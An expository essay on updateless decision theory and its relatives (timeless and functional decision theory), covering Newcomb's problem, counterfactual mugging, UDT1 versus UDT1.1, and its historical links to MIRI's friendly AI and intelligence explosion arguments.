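# Updateless decision theory, the intelligence explosion and friendly AI: their status and the main objections

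## The three ideas and how they came to be linked

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice. According to UDT, an agent should follow the policy that had the highest expected utility, judged by the probabilities it held before it observed anything, whatever it has observed since. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. The intelligence explosion thesis is a forecast that once AI does the work of improving AI, its abilities will grow rapidly and the growth will reinforce itself. The friendly AI thesis is that a very capable AI will be dangerous to humanity unless its designers give it goals that are and remain good for people.

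The three ideas seem to have little to do with one another, and the link between them is mostly historical. During the 2000s a small group of writers, centred on a research institute in California and later on the web forum LessWrong, began discussing all three together. Some of them thought that progress on updateless decision theory would help with the danger that the other two ideas describe. Their reasons started with a dispute in decision theory that was by then forty years old.

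### Expected utility, prior and updating

The usual way for an agent to compare acts with uncertain results is by their expected utility. An outcome's utility is a number for how much the agent values it, and an act's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the forum post that founded UDT, uses the example of an urn that holds five red balls and five white ones. Suppose an agent that values money in proportion to its amount can buy a ticket for $4.80 that pays $10 if the next ball out is red. Half the balls are red, so the ticket has an expected payout of $5, and buying it brings an expected gain of 20 cents.

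The probability of one half is the agent's prior, the probability it holds before taking in the evidence. A red ball is then drawn and not put back. To update, the agent replaces its prior with a conditional probability, which is the prior probability that both balls are red divided by the prior probability that the first one is. That is (1/2 × 4/9) ÷ 1/2, or 4/9, which matches the four red balls among the nine that remain. A second ticket at the same price now has an expected payout of about $4.44, so the agent should refuse it. If the first ball had been white, the chance of red would have risen to 5/9 and the second ticket would have been worth buying.

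If the agent instead had to write instructions about the second ticket before the first draw, it would work from the prior alone and write "buy after white, refuse after red". It would have made the same decisions after seeing the draw. Dai used a version of the urn example, in which an AI is scored on the accuracy of its forecasts, to make the point that an agent that never explicitly updates can still behave as if it did. The two methods can lead to different decisions when the agent's response to one observation affects how it would have fared had it observed something else. A good enough predictor can create this dependence.

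### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick introduced the best-known puzzle about predictors in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing, and may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor, whom writers on LessWrong usually call Omega, has already forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left the box empty if it predicted that the agent would take both. The agent knows all of this.

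| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. The predictor has gone by the time the agent chooses, so nothing the agent does can change whether the million is in the box. If the probability that it is there is *q*, taking one box has an expected value of *q* × $1,000,000, and taking both has an expected value of *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is therefore worth $1,000 more, whatever *q* is. Making the predictor infallible does not change this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, because an agent who took one box and got the million would still have done better by taking both.

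Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. EDT weights each outcome by its probability given the act, and here the act is excellent evidence about the forecast. In Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the agent is 95 per cent confident in the predictor. Taking one box then has an expected value of 0.95 × 1,000,000, or 950,000, while taking both has an expected value of 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000, or 51,000. At these stakes, EDT favours one box if the forecast is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

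Each side has an argument it finds nearly decisive. One-boxers point out that nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with $1 million, while nearly everyone who takes two leaves with $1,000. Two-boxers reply that business-class passengers are richer than economy passengers, but buying a business-class ticket doesn't make anyone rich. On this view, one-boxers were lucky in the options they had, and each of them left $1,000 behind. Schwarz adds that a friend who had looked inside the opaque box and wanted the agent to have as much money as possible would advise taking both boxes, whatever she had seen. An agent who already knows what this advice would be seems to have no excuse for ignoring it.

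EDT has an awkward case of its own, which explains why not all one-boxers adopted it. Suppose that smoking does not cause cancer, but a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. Schwarz gives smoking a value of 1 and cancer −10, and sets the probability of cancer at 0.8 for smokers and 0.2 for non-smokers. The evidential value of smoking is then −7, against −2 for abstaining, so followers of EDT give up a harmless pleasure to avoid evidence that they have the gene, even though abstaining cannot remove it. Followers of CDT smoke. Many people want to agree with CDT here and with EDT in Newcomb's problem, but neither theory gives both answers.

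Philosophers have argued about Newcomb's problem for more than fifty years without reaching a consensus. Causal decision theorists do concede that, by their own standard, an agent who expects to meet the predictor should turn itself into a one-boxer in advance, since doing so before the prediction causes the predictor to fill the box. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a causal theorist can accept that acquiring this disposition is rational and still call the act of one-boxing irrational when the time comes. That position may be tolerable for humans, who cannot easily change their own dispositions and so can make only limited use of the advice to become one-boxers.

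### From Good's machine to Dai's post

For decades, people who thought about AI had been interested in the possibility of a computer program rewiring itself. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultra-intelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. He observed that designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better machines.

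On July 27, 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it reported on its tax forms that its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The founders were at first less worried than the word "Friendly" suggests. The institute, which has called itself MIRI since 2013, says that its original goal was to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, and that Yudkowsky realised some time between 2000 and 2003 that such an AI might not share human values. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) set out features that he thought a benevolent AI would need, and a 2004 paper considered whose wishes it should serve.

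Self-improvement could threaten an AI's good goals, because an AI that improves itself rewrites its own code, and its goals are part of that code. To be confident that the goals would survive, its designers would have to understand how it chooses among possible new versions of itself, which is a question for decision theory. Yudkowsky's biography on the website Edge lists among his main concerns a "reflective decision theory", which could be a foundation for describing agents that keep stable preferences while they rewrite their source code.

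CDT looked like a poor candidate for an AI's decision theory. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, applied to machines the concession that causal theorists make about preparing in advance. An AI with free access to its own code can easily commit itself to a future choice. If it starts out as a two-boxer and expects to meet a predictor, it will edit itself into a one-boxer, because that is the better choice by CDT's own standard. More generally, an AI that expected problems of this kind, without knowing their exact form, would have reason to become an agent that does well on all of them. Yudkowsky wanted to know what that agent would be like, so that designers could build it from the start.

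This argument is good, but it does not show that the AI's goals are in danger. A machine that rewrites itself to take one box does so to get the million, and it still has that goal afterwards. The edit changes its method of choosing. The designers lose out, because they carefully analysed one decision procedure and now have to deal with another. The causal reason for the edit also applies only to forecasts that the predictor has not yet made, since no edit can affect earlier ones.

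Yudkowsky published the argument on Overcoming Bias, a blog that the economist Robin Hanson had started in November 2006. The two men debated the intelligence explosion there at length in late 2008. In February 2009 Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, with his earlier posts as its first material, and both the decision theory and the readers moved there with him. By this time a newcomer could read about Newcomb's problem, self-improving AI and the danger of unfriendly goals in one author's essays, often within a few days.

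According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, Vladimir Nesov posted a puzzle called counterfactual mugging on March 19, 2009. A predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for money. On tails, it pays the agent a much larger sum, but only if it forecasts that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, an agent expects to gain by being the kind that pays, but once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses it money.

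By then Yudkowsky had worked out most of a replacement for CDT, which he called timeless decision theory, but he had not written it up. In a post of July 20, 2009, *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*, he reported that it handled Newcomb's problem and the case of a traveller stranded in the desert, whom a driver will rescue only if convinced that the traveller will pay once in town. It did not handle Nesov's coin. Yudkowsky was sure that the agent should pay, since an agent expecting many such offers would rewrite itself into one that pays. But his theory had no general way to let a decision depend on probabilities that the agent had since revised. He said he was publishing the unsolved problem because someone at the institute's summer project had asked for a separable piece of friendly AI research to hand to others, and this was the only one he could think of.

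Dai's post appeared on August 13, twenty-four days later. Dai wrote that he had tried to combine ideas from the forum with some of his own because there seemed little hope that Yudkowsky would publish soon. He asked readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, with access to their own source code and a string of data containing all their memories and perceptions. They were then to ask what would follow if that code returned one output instead of another. The resulting procedure had no explicit updating step. He first applied it to counterfactual mugging, where it paid. The name "updateless decision theory" came later. Yudkowsky replied within a week with a summary of his own approach, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. He followed it in 2010 with a full paper, in which he argued that followers of both CDT and EDT would choose to imitate a timeless agent on a large class of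 problems if they could.

### Why the claims stand or fall separately

Dai's path to UDT suggests that the theory doesn't depend on any view about AI, even though his post is about an AI from its first lines. His later *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* (2012) has ten entries, including Newcomb's problem, the Prisoner's Dilemma, uncertainty about mathematics, and the question of how to decide anything if all possible worlds exist. A couple mention formal models of machine reasoners, but none concerns an intelligence explosion or the goals of a powerful AI. In the discussion below the list, he described his interest as "mostly philosophical" and traced it to 1997, when he had no interest in AI and was wondering how people would reason about probabilities once minds could be copied.

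Academic philosophers were approaching similar ideas independently of work on AI. David Gauthier had argued in 1994 for choosing whole policies. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, finished three months before Dai's post, examined agents whom standard decision theory leads to disaster because they cannot bind themselves to a plan. He concluded that philosophers should abandon the defence, which some had offered, that such disasters don't count against the theory. Counterfactual mugging raises the same question, and answering it doesn't require a view on self-improving machines.

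The forecast and the warning are also separable, as the institute's early history shows. In 2000 its founders expected AI to improve itself and wanted this to happen sooner, before Yudkowsky saw the machine's values as a serious problem. One can also accept the warning and reject the forecast, because an AI that took fifty years to become very capable could still end up with goals that are bad for people. Slower progress would give its makers more chances to notice and correct a mistake, so the forecast affects how urgent the problem is and how many attempts they get to solve it, but it does not settle whether good goals have to be designed in.

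An objection to one claim therefore doesn't necessarily apply to the others. If AI progress turns out to be gradual, the choice facing the agent in Nesov's predictor problem is unchanged. If that agent ought to keep its money, updateless decision theory is no longer a candidate for part of a safe AI's design, but the reasons to fear unfriendly AI remain. The institute's research programme was more open to objection than any of the three ideas, because it also depended on the premise that building a safe AI requires a correct theory of choice.

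## What updateless decision theory says

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai calls the agent's source code S, its input (memories and perceptions) X, and its output (the decision) Y. The agent can't find out what to do by running S, because the question is what S should be.

### Choosing an output

The agent compares the possible outputs by their consequences. Some of these are easy to trace. If a program calls S with input X and S returns Y, anyone who can read the rest of the program can work out what it does with Y. Other programs depend on S without calling it. If a program uses a different routine that always gives the same output as S, then what S returns also determines what that routine returns. The connection can be looser, as when a routine always returns the first bit of S's output. Dai calls these effects the logical consequences of Y. The theory therefore covers predictors,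 because a predictor that reliably forecasts S must contain something whose output matches S's.

Dai treats the physical universe as another program, a huge one with S running somewhere inside it. The agent may not know which program that is, so S comes with a list of the programs the agent cares about (P1, P2, P3 and so on). An execution history, E1, is a complete record of what happens when P1 runs. S also comes with a utility function U, which gives a number to every possible combination of histories, with one history per program.

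The remaining component is what Dai calls a "mathematical intuition". Even with the full text of a program, an agent can rarely be certain what the program will do, just as a person can understand the instruction "find the trillionth prime number" without knowing the answer. The mathematical intuition represents this uncertainty by giving, for each output Y, the probability of every combination of histories, assuming that S returns Y when given X.

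The algorithm itself is then short:

1. Receive the input X and list the possible outputs.
2. For each output Y, get the probability of every combination of histories from the mathematical intuition.
3. Multiply each probability by the utility of that combination, and add up the results.
4. Return the output with the highest total.

McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the total for an output Y as

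EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

where M is the mathematical intuition and the sum runs over every combination of histories E. Dai described the procedure as a brute-force search only to keep it simple. He expected a real machine to find the best output in some cleverer way.

### Counterfactual mugging, and where the updating went

None of the four steps updates a probability on X. Dai's treatment of Nesov's coin puzzle, counterfactual mugging, shows what happens instead.

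Dai writes the puzzle as a program P that runs once for each side of the coin. The agent starts both runs with $100. In the heads run, P calls S with the input "heads" and takes away the $100 if S returns "give $100". In the tails run, P calls a prediction routine instead of S. The routine forecasts what S would return on the input "heads", and P adds $10,000 to the agent's balance if the forecast is "give $100". The agent's utility is the average of its final balances in the two runs. With a reliable predictor, the figures are as follows.

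| Output of S on "heads" | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give $100 | $0 | $10,100 | 5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | 100 |

So S pays. An agent that updated on seeing heads would strike out the tails column, compare $0 with $100, and refuse.

The predictor doesn't have to be very good. Dai requires only that paying makes a forecast of payment more likely by a large enough margin. Let *p* be the probability that the predictor forecasts payment if S pays, and *q* the probability that it forecasts payment if S refuses. With Dai's numbers, paying is worth 50 + 5,000*p* and refusing is worth 100 + 5,000*q*, so paying is better whenever *p* exceeds *q* by more than one percentage point.

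The odds of the coin sit in an unexpected place in this calculation. The mathematical intuition deals only with uncertainty about how programs run, and here that means uncertainty about the prediction routine. The two halves belong to the utility function. When the agent's preferences about one world don't depend on what happens in another, U takes the form

U(E1, E2, …) = Σ pr(Pi) · ui(Ei)

where ui is the value of what happens in world Pi and pr(Pi) is the weight that the agent gives to that world. These weights do the job of the prior. They are part of S's code, so the sight of a coin that has landed heads leaves them as they were. The input's job is to tell the algorithm which of its outputs is now at issue, in this case S("heads").

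In ordinary situations, this agent still acts as though it takes its evidence into account. Many programs on its list never call S with the input X and contain nothing else that depends on what S returns for X. They run the same way whichever output S gives, so they add the same amount to every total in step 3, and the algorithm can leave them out of the comparison. Dai points out that the agent doesn't need to set their probabilities to zero and scale up the rest, as an updating agent would. For instance, if we delete the predictor from the tails run, the agent ends that run with $100 whatever it does on heads. The tails run then adds 50 to both totals, and UDT keeps the money, as any other theory would.

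In *Another attempt to explain UDT*, the LessWrong contributor cousin_it (2010) described worlds in which the agent's copies have different knowledge as adding only a constant term to expected utility. That is right as long as nothing in those worlds tracks what the agent does here. A predictor does track it, so the tails run stays in the sum even though no copy of the agent in that run ever sees heads. In *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, AlephNeil (2010) gives perhaps the plainest summary of the resulting rule, which is that the agent stops conditioning on what it sees and chooses whatever maximises unconditional expected utility.

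### How the theory reproduces ordinary learning

Dai's second example is the urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, an AI has to state a probability that the next ball will be red, and it sees each ball afterwards. Its score for each draw is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came out. A confident correct forecast scores close to zero, a forecast of one half scores −1, and a confident mistake scores far lower. The AI's goal is to maximise its average score over all the orders in which the balls could come out.

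Consider what it should answer after a first red ball. Its answer on the input "red" affects only the runs in which the first ball is red. Measured by the original probabilities, the weight of "red, then red" is 5/10 × 4/9, or 2/9, and the weight of "red, then white" is 5/10 × 5/9, or 5/18. If the AI answers *p*, this part of its expected score is

2/9 · log *p* + 5/18 · log (1 − *p*)

An expression of this form is highest when *p* equals the first weight divided by the sum of both weights, which here is 4/9. Updating gives the same answer because it only divides both weights by the same constant, the probability of a red first ball, and this doesn't change where the expression peaks.

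The same reasoning applies at every later draw, so the best answer is always the number of red balls left divided by the number of balls left. In Dai's sample run the balls were red, red, white, white, red, red, red, and then white three times. The AI's forecasts were 0.5, 0.44, 0.375, 0.43, 0.5, 0.4, 0.25 and then zero for the last three, and its total score was about −7.98. Any other order would have given the same score, because the ten probabilities the AI gives to the colours that come out always multiply to 1/252, and there are 252 ways to arrange five red balls and five white ones. An AI that ignored the draws and answered one half every time would have scored −10.

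Dai adds that S could find good forecasts without deducing the rule. It could generate a random function from histories to forecasts, calculate the average score it would get by following that function, repeat this many times, and keep the best function. This method differs slightly from the algorithm's four steps, because it compares whole functions, while the algorithm chooses one output for the one input it has received. Dai had assumed that the two were equivalent.

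### Two copies that must choose differently

In February 2010 Dai published a case in which they don't. Two copies of the same agent must each choose A or B without communicating. One copy receives the input "1" and the other receives "2". Each copy gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing if they match. Both copies care about the total, so they want the combined $20.

The obvious plan is for copy 1 to choose A and copy 2 to choose B. But the original algorithm, which Dai now calls UDT1, doesn't compare plans. Copy 1 asks what would follow if S returned A on the input "1". Supposing this doesn't determine what S returns on "2", which is a separate mathematical fact, and nothing in the situation makes A a more natural choice for either number. If copy 1 thinks its twin is equally likely to choose either letter, then A and B both have an expected value of $10. Copy 2 faces the same tie.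 Since they run the same code, they may well break the tie in the same way, such as by choosing the first letter in the alphabet, and receive nothing.

One can defend UDT1 here by giving it a suitable mathematical intuition, M. If copy 1 is certain that copy 2 will choose B, and copy 2 is certain that copy 1 will choose A, then each picks the right letter and they collect the $20. The formal definition allows this because it hardly restricts M. But this is a weak defence, because whoever built that intuition had to solve the problem first and then write the solution into the agent's beliefs.

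UDT1 can also go wrong when there is no tie to break. In an example from LessWrong's reference entry on UDT, an experimenter flips a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice of $10 or $20. The experimenter also simulates what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two choices differ. The best plan is clearly to take $20 whichever way the coin lands. Suppose, though, that a UDT1 agent starts out believing, with probability *r*, that it would have taken $10 on the other side. Taking $10 is then worth 10*r* and taking $20 is worth 20(1 − *r*), so it takes $10 whenever *r* is more than two thirds. If it has the same belief about itself on both sides, the belief comes true and the agent gets $10 instead of $20.

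Dai's repair, UDT1.1, is to choose the plan first. When the agent receives X, it puts X aside and considers every map *f* from inputs to outputs that it could be following. It calculates

EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, E) · U(E)

where M(*f*, E) is now the probability of the combination of histories E if the agent follows *f* everywhere. It finds the map with the highest total, looks up X in that map, and returns the output it finds there.

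In the two-copies case there are four maps. "Always A" and "always B" are worth nothing, while "A on 1, B on 2" and "B on 1, A on 2" are worth $20 each. The tie between the two good maps no longer does any harm. Both copies go through the same list with the same tie-breaking rule, so they settle on the same good map, and either one makes them choose differently. With the coin, "take $20 either way" is worth $20, "take $10 either way" is worth $10 and the mixed plans are worth nothing, so what the agent believed about itself beforehand no longer matters.

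As McAllister notes, the search for the best map doesn't use the input. An agent could carry it out once, store the result, and never calculate an expected utility again. A commenter on Dai's original post had suggested something similar: S should imagine its creator, with unlimited time and computing power, writing a table of the best output for every possible input, and then return the entry for X.

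UDT1.1 requires a much larger search than UDT1. An agent with two possible actions and twenty possible inputs compares two outputs under UDT1 and 2^20 maps, a little over a million, under UDT1.1. This doesn't matter for a theory of what an ideal agent would do, but no real machine could list its policies this way. The repair is also simplest when every agent involved has the same code and preferences, as Dai's two copies do.

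UDT1.1 chooses a map from inputs to outputs, which is a policy, so it fits the definition of UDT as choosing the policy that is best according to the prior. It is also what people now usually mean by UDT. The two versions agree in counterfactual mugging, because only the output on "heads" affects the result.

### Timeless and functional decision theory

Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory starts from a puzzle about two calculators. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, he imagines one on Mars and one on Venus, both computing 123 × 456. Suppose someone knows exactly how both machines are built but hasn't done the multiplication. By the usual rules for causal graphs (diagrams with arrows from causes to effects), her uncertainties about the two displays should be independent, because she already knows everything that causes them. Yet if she hears that the calculator on Mars shows 56,088,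 she will conclude that the one on Venus does too. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node to the graph for the answer to the multiplication, with arrows to both displays.

An agent's decision is also the answer to a calculation, so it gets a node as well. Under timeless decision theory, the agent imagines setting this node to each possible output, works out what would change downstream, and chooses the output with the best results. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's act and the predictor's forecast are both downstream of the node, so when the agent imagines setting it to "one box", the opaque box is full in that imagined case.

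The theory is nevertheless updateful, meaning that the agent evaluates its options using the probabilities it holds after updating on what it has learned. This is why Yudkowsky got stuck on Nesov's coin. After heads, the agent gives the tails world a probability of zero. Imagining a different output doesn't change that probability, because the coin doesn't depend on the agent's calculation. The traveller whom a driver has rescued from the desert also knows where he is, but his being in town does depend on his calculation, since the driver wouldn't have picked up someone who was going to refuse. He can still reason that if his output were "refuse", he would be in the desert.

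The Arbital encyclopedia entry *Updateless decision theories*, which credits both Nesov and Dai as inventors of UDT, distinguishes UDT from timeless decision theory by the problems each can fairly be said to handle. Timeless decision theory handles problems in which the agent's payoff depends only on what it does given what it has actually perceived. UDT also handles problems in which the payoff depends on what the agent would have done given other perceptions.

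Yudkowsky later adopted the updateless approach himself. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, define functional decision theory (FDT) as the view that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, and ask which output of that very function would lead to the best outcome. They say that two physical systems "subjunctively depend" on a function when both of them compute it. Two calculators working out the same sum are related in this way, and so are an agent and an accurate model of the agent in a predictor's head. Two calculators that both happen to be pink are not, because a change in the colour of one would leave the other as it was. Their rule is

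FDT(P, G, x) = the act *a* that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = *a*))

Here P is the agent's probability distribution, G is a graph of what depends on what, x is what the agent has observed, and V is the value of the outcome. The "do" means that the agent sets the node for its function's output directly and leaves unchanged whatever doesn't depend on it. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, taking one box has an expected value of $990,000 and taking both has an expected value of $11,000. A causal decision theorist also uses "do", but applies it to the physical act, and the contents of the box don't depend on that act.

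FDT also treats observations differently from CDT. A causal agent conditions its probabilities on what it observes, whereas an FDT agent keeps its probabilities and intervenes on a different node, the one for its function's output on that observation. If it sees heads in Dai's version of Nesov's puzzle, it considers what would happen if its function returned "pay" on heads. It pays because it still assigns probability to both heads and tails. The formula chooses one act at a time, as UDT1 does, but Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version that chooses whole policies.

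| Theory | What the agent chooses | What it conditions on | What counts as depending on the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDT1 | One output, for the input it has received | Nothing | Whatever the mathematical intuition makes more or less likely, given that output |
| UDT1.1 | A whole map from inputs to outputs | Nothing | Whatever the mathematical intuition makes more or less likely, given that map |
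| Timeless decision theory | The output of the calculation it is running | What it has observed | Whatever lies downstream of that output in a graph that includes logical facts |
| FDT | Its function's output for the input it has received, or a whole policy | Nothing | Whatever subjunctively depends on that function |

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, break UDT down into two ideas. UDT chooses policies instead of acts, and it judges a choice by what follows logically from the algorithm's output. They credit the second idea to Yudkowsky and, independently, to the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. Neither idea is enough alone. An agent that chose policies but judged them by their causal effects would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where there is nothing to observe and the prediction has already been made. Timeless decision theory judges choices by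 their logical consequences but doesn't choose policies, and it refuses to pay after heads.

UDT and FDT differ mainly in how they work out the logical part. FDT takes its method from causal decision theory, which is to draw a graph, set a node and follow the arrows. LessWrong's entry describes UDT as closer to EDT, since the agent considers how probable each outcome is given its choice. The entry quotes Soares's recollection that Dai didn't endorse FDT's graphs and was holding out for a method that conditions on logical facts as one does on ordinary evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention the possibility of such an "evidential version of FDT", but they didn't use it because nobody had a definition of conditional probability that worked when the condition was a false statement of logic.

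AlephNeil argues that even if UDT resembles EDT, it gives the right answer when a gene causes both smoking and cancer. The gene can influence the decision only by determining part of the agent's source code in advance, and UDT selects the code as if none of it were already fixed. The supposed correlation between the gene and the decision then disappears, and the agent smokes. One reader who otherwise liked the explanation said that recasting the problem to get the right answer seemed like cheating. The complaint has some force, because the recasting happens before the algorithm starts, in the description of the world that someone gives it.

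### What the formalism leaves blank

A UDT agent needs three things that the theory doesn't supply. One is the utility function over programs. People have preferences about food, friends and the future, not about execution histories. To give an agent human preferences, someone would have to translate them into preferences about execution histories, which requires finding the people and things we care about inside a mathematical description of a universe. *Towards a New Decision Theory* lists this faithful translation as a major open problem. Dai made it harder by suggesting that the list of programs should by default cover every mathematical structure, because we can't rule out that all of them are physically real.

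The theory also doesn't specify which prior to use. Some discussions on LessWrong assumed a universal prior, which gives some weight to every computable world and more to simpler ones, but cousin_it didn't regard this as part of UDT itself, which can use any prior. The worked examples use small priors made for the purpose, such as a fair coin or a well-mixed urn, whose probabilities nobody disputes.

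The largest gap is the mathematical intuition. McAllister's version requires only that it supply non-negative probabilities that add up to one for each input and output. That version leaves open how the intuition calculates them, and even how much of the programs' source code it can use. Dai called the handling of mathematical uncertainty an open problem, and described maximising expected utility under it as a temporary placeholder.

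UDT's best-known answers all depend on how this gap is filled. If an agent's mathematical intuition gives the predictor's forecast the same probability whatever S returns, the agent can follow Dai's algorithm exactly and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and keep its $100 in counterfactual mugging. To get the usual answers, one has to write the world-program so that the forecast varies with S's output, and a causal decision theorist can object that this assumes what is in dispute. Dai's supporters can reply that the puzzles stipulate an accurate predictor, and that a forecast wouldn't be accurate if it stayed the same whatever the agent did. But a causal theorist accepts that the forecast matches the act. She denies that the forecast would have been different if the agent had acted differently, and the algorithm can't settle that question because the answer is one of its inputs.

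## The case for choosing policies by the prior

People who favour UDT therefore have to argue for it on grounds outside the algorithm. Most of their arguments start from the fact that an agent who follows one of the older theories, CDT or EDT, would sometimes give up a great deal to stop itself from following that theory later.

### Paying to be bound

An agent is dynamically consistent if, when the time comes, it still wants to do what it planned. Followers of CDT and EDT are not dynamically consistent in the standard example, transparent Newcomb, where the agent can see into both boxes before choosing. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), the predictor puts the million in the second box if and only if it expects the agent to take just that box when it sees that both are full.

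Followers of CDT again take both boxes, and this time followers of EDT do too. In the original problem, taking both was evidence that the opaque box was empty, but an agent who can see the million dollars already knows it is there. There are four possible policies, and with a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time, their expected winnings are as follows.

| If the million is there | If it is missing | Expected winnings |
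|---|---|---|
| Take one box | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take one box | Take one box | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one box | $10,010 |

CDT and EDT agents follow the policy in the third row. According to *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), either kind of agent would bind itself in advance to the first row's policy if it could. It should be willing to pay up to $979,010 to do so. A UDT agent follows that policy without being bound, so it doesn't need to pay.

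Another problem for EDT is that its followers would pay up to $979,000 for a blindfold, provided the predictor knew they would be wearing it. With the second box hidden, they would be back in the original Newcomb's problem, where they take one box and expect $990,000. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that followers of FDT never put a negative value on information, because they always act as they would have committed themselves to act. An updateless agent even gains $10 on average from seeing the boxes, since it can take the $1,000 when the predictor has wrongly left out the million.

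The best policy doesn't always look so sensible. Suppose the predictor fills the second box only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing that box empty, would leave the $1,000. The best policy is then to take both boxes when the million is there and to leave the $1,000 when it isn't. Its expected value is $990,990, but one time in a hundred the agent sees the $1,000, leaves it and gets nothing.

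The case of the traveller stranded in the desert, known as Parfit's hitchhiker after the philosopher Derek Parfit, has the same structure. Being safely in town corresponds to seeing the million, and paying the driver corresponds to leaving the $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the two choices are exactly equivalent, although paying the driver seems much more natural than leaving money in a box. They suggest that our intuitions differ because the vivid image is death in the desert in one case and the visible cash in the other, or because the hitchhiker's choice has moral overtones. The second explanation somewhat helps a causal theorist, because a traveller who cares about gratitude or keeping his word has an ordinary reason to pay. The example therefore supports UDT only if we imagine someone who cares only about his own life and money, and our intuition that he should pay may then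 be weaker.

The argument also assumes that a theory is at fault if its followers need to be bound. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne denied this in 2004. They held that the ability to bind oneself is very useful but that an agent without it need not be irrational, and they gave an example that involves no predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them all to Eve within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, but if she accepts infinitely many pieces she will be expelled from Eden, which is worth −10. Accepting any given piece leaves her slightly better off, whatever she does about the others, so she accepts every piece and ends up with −9. If Eve could bind herself to stop after the hundredth piece, she would get nearly the whole apple and stay in Eden.

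Meacham replies that a problem with a binding option is a different problem. To say that Eve would have been fine if she could have bound herself is only to say that she would have been fine in some other situation. He accepts that nobody should blame a theory for a disaster that no theory could avoid without binding. But he constructs one that avoids it, called cohesive decision theory, which requires the agent to act on the strategy it would have bound itself to at the start. The value of a complete strategy *s* is

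CoEU(*s*) = Σ ic(*w* : *s*) · iu(*w*)

where ic stands for the agent's initial probabilities, iu for its initial utilities, and the sum runs over all possible worlds *w*. In the evidential version of the theory, ic(*w* : *s*) is the probability of *w* given that the agent follows *s*. The causal version replaces it with a measure of what following *s* would bring about.

This is nearly UDT's rule, but it doesn't refer to source code. The causal version differs from UDT in Newcomb's problem if the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born, because the agent's strategy could not have caused that forecast. The evidential version agrees with UDT there, and it also takes one box in transparent Newcomb. In a footnote, Meacham counts this last result against the theory, as one of its counterintuitive consequences, but UDT's defenders often lead with the same case.

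His other example of a drawback is an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere at her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so cohesive decision theory recommends going. The same objection applies to UDT1.1 if we use it to advise people, because it also evaluates each policy by assuming that the agent will follow it in every situation. The objection is weaker against UDT as a design for a machine that will reliably carry out its policy.

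Several people asked Meacham why an agent should do what seems reasonable by its initial probabilities instead of its current ones. He answered that the question assumes what is in dispute, that being reasonable means maximising expected utility by one's current probabilities. He thinks we are justified in accepting a decision rule to the extent that its prescriptions are intuitively correct. That standard is fair, but it makes the argument from binding only as strong as our intuitions about cases, and people's intuitions differ about what to do when both the million and the thousand are visible.

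### Agents that leave their own code alone

A related test, which Meacham takes from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, is whether an agent following a decision rule would choose that same rule if it could choose which to follow. EDT fails this test in transparent Newcomb, and CDT fails it in Satan's apple. An agent that can rewrite its own code will drop a rule that fails this test, as Yudkowsky argued about CDT.

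Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, proved what they believe are the first published theorems about whether UDT passes a test of this sort. They say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them over time. Earlier researchers had mostly studied tiling for agents that must prove that their actions meet some criterion. Löb's theorem, which limits how far a formal system can prove that its own proofs are sound, was an obstacle to that work. It is not an obstacle for agents that reason with probabilities, so Demski and his co-authors could try a simpler approach.

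In their model, a self-modifying action forces the agent's policy to include particular responses to particular observations. Each such action has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unchanged, as when a robot only pretends to alter its own circuits with a soldering iron. So for every policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without it.

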